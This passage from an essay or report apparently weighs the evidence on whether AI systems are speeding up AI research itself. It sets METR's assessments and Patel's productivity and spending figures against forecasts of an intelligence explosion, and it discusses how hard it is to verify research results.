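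Other measures are weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight. People answered quickly, and a faster programmer doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure. Patel also reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. Those figures measure computing use, which may have little to do with how much the agents discovered.

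METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. A separate report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But people still direct the work, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Forethought, Reed and the modest argument all predict fast progress on such tasks, so the acceleration doesn't show which of them is right about other skills.

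A lasting doubling in the speed of AI development would fit ten years of progress into five. That wouldn't be an explosion, which requires the speed to keep rising, and one year of data can't show whether it will.

Patel, who earlier thought that models would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of the results in mathematics. He argues that the persistence and broad knowledge that let models solve open problems should be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works and don't need a new theory to explain it. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions, and replies that they solved a Millennium problem without this ability.

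The comparison leaves out how difficult it can be to check results. A computer can check a formal proof without running a new experiment, but testing a new training method requires training a model. Even then, an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. The agents that tried to answer two unpublished research questions could run hundreds of small experiments, but they made poor decisions about what to do next. If AI systems can learn to make those decisions well from the results of their own experiments, Forethought's first phase may end soon. If they need many completed projects to learn from, the first phase will take much longer, even if the systems write all the code.
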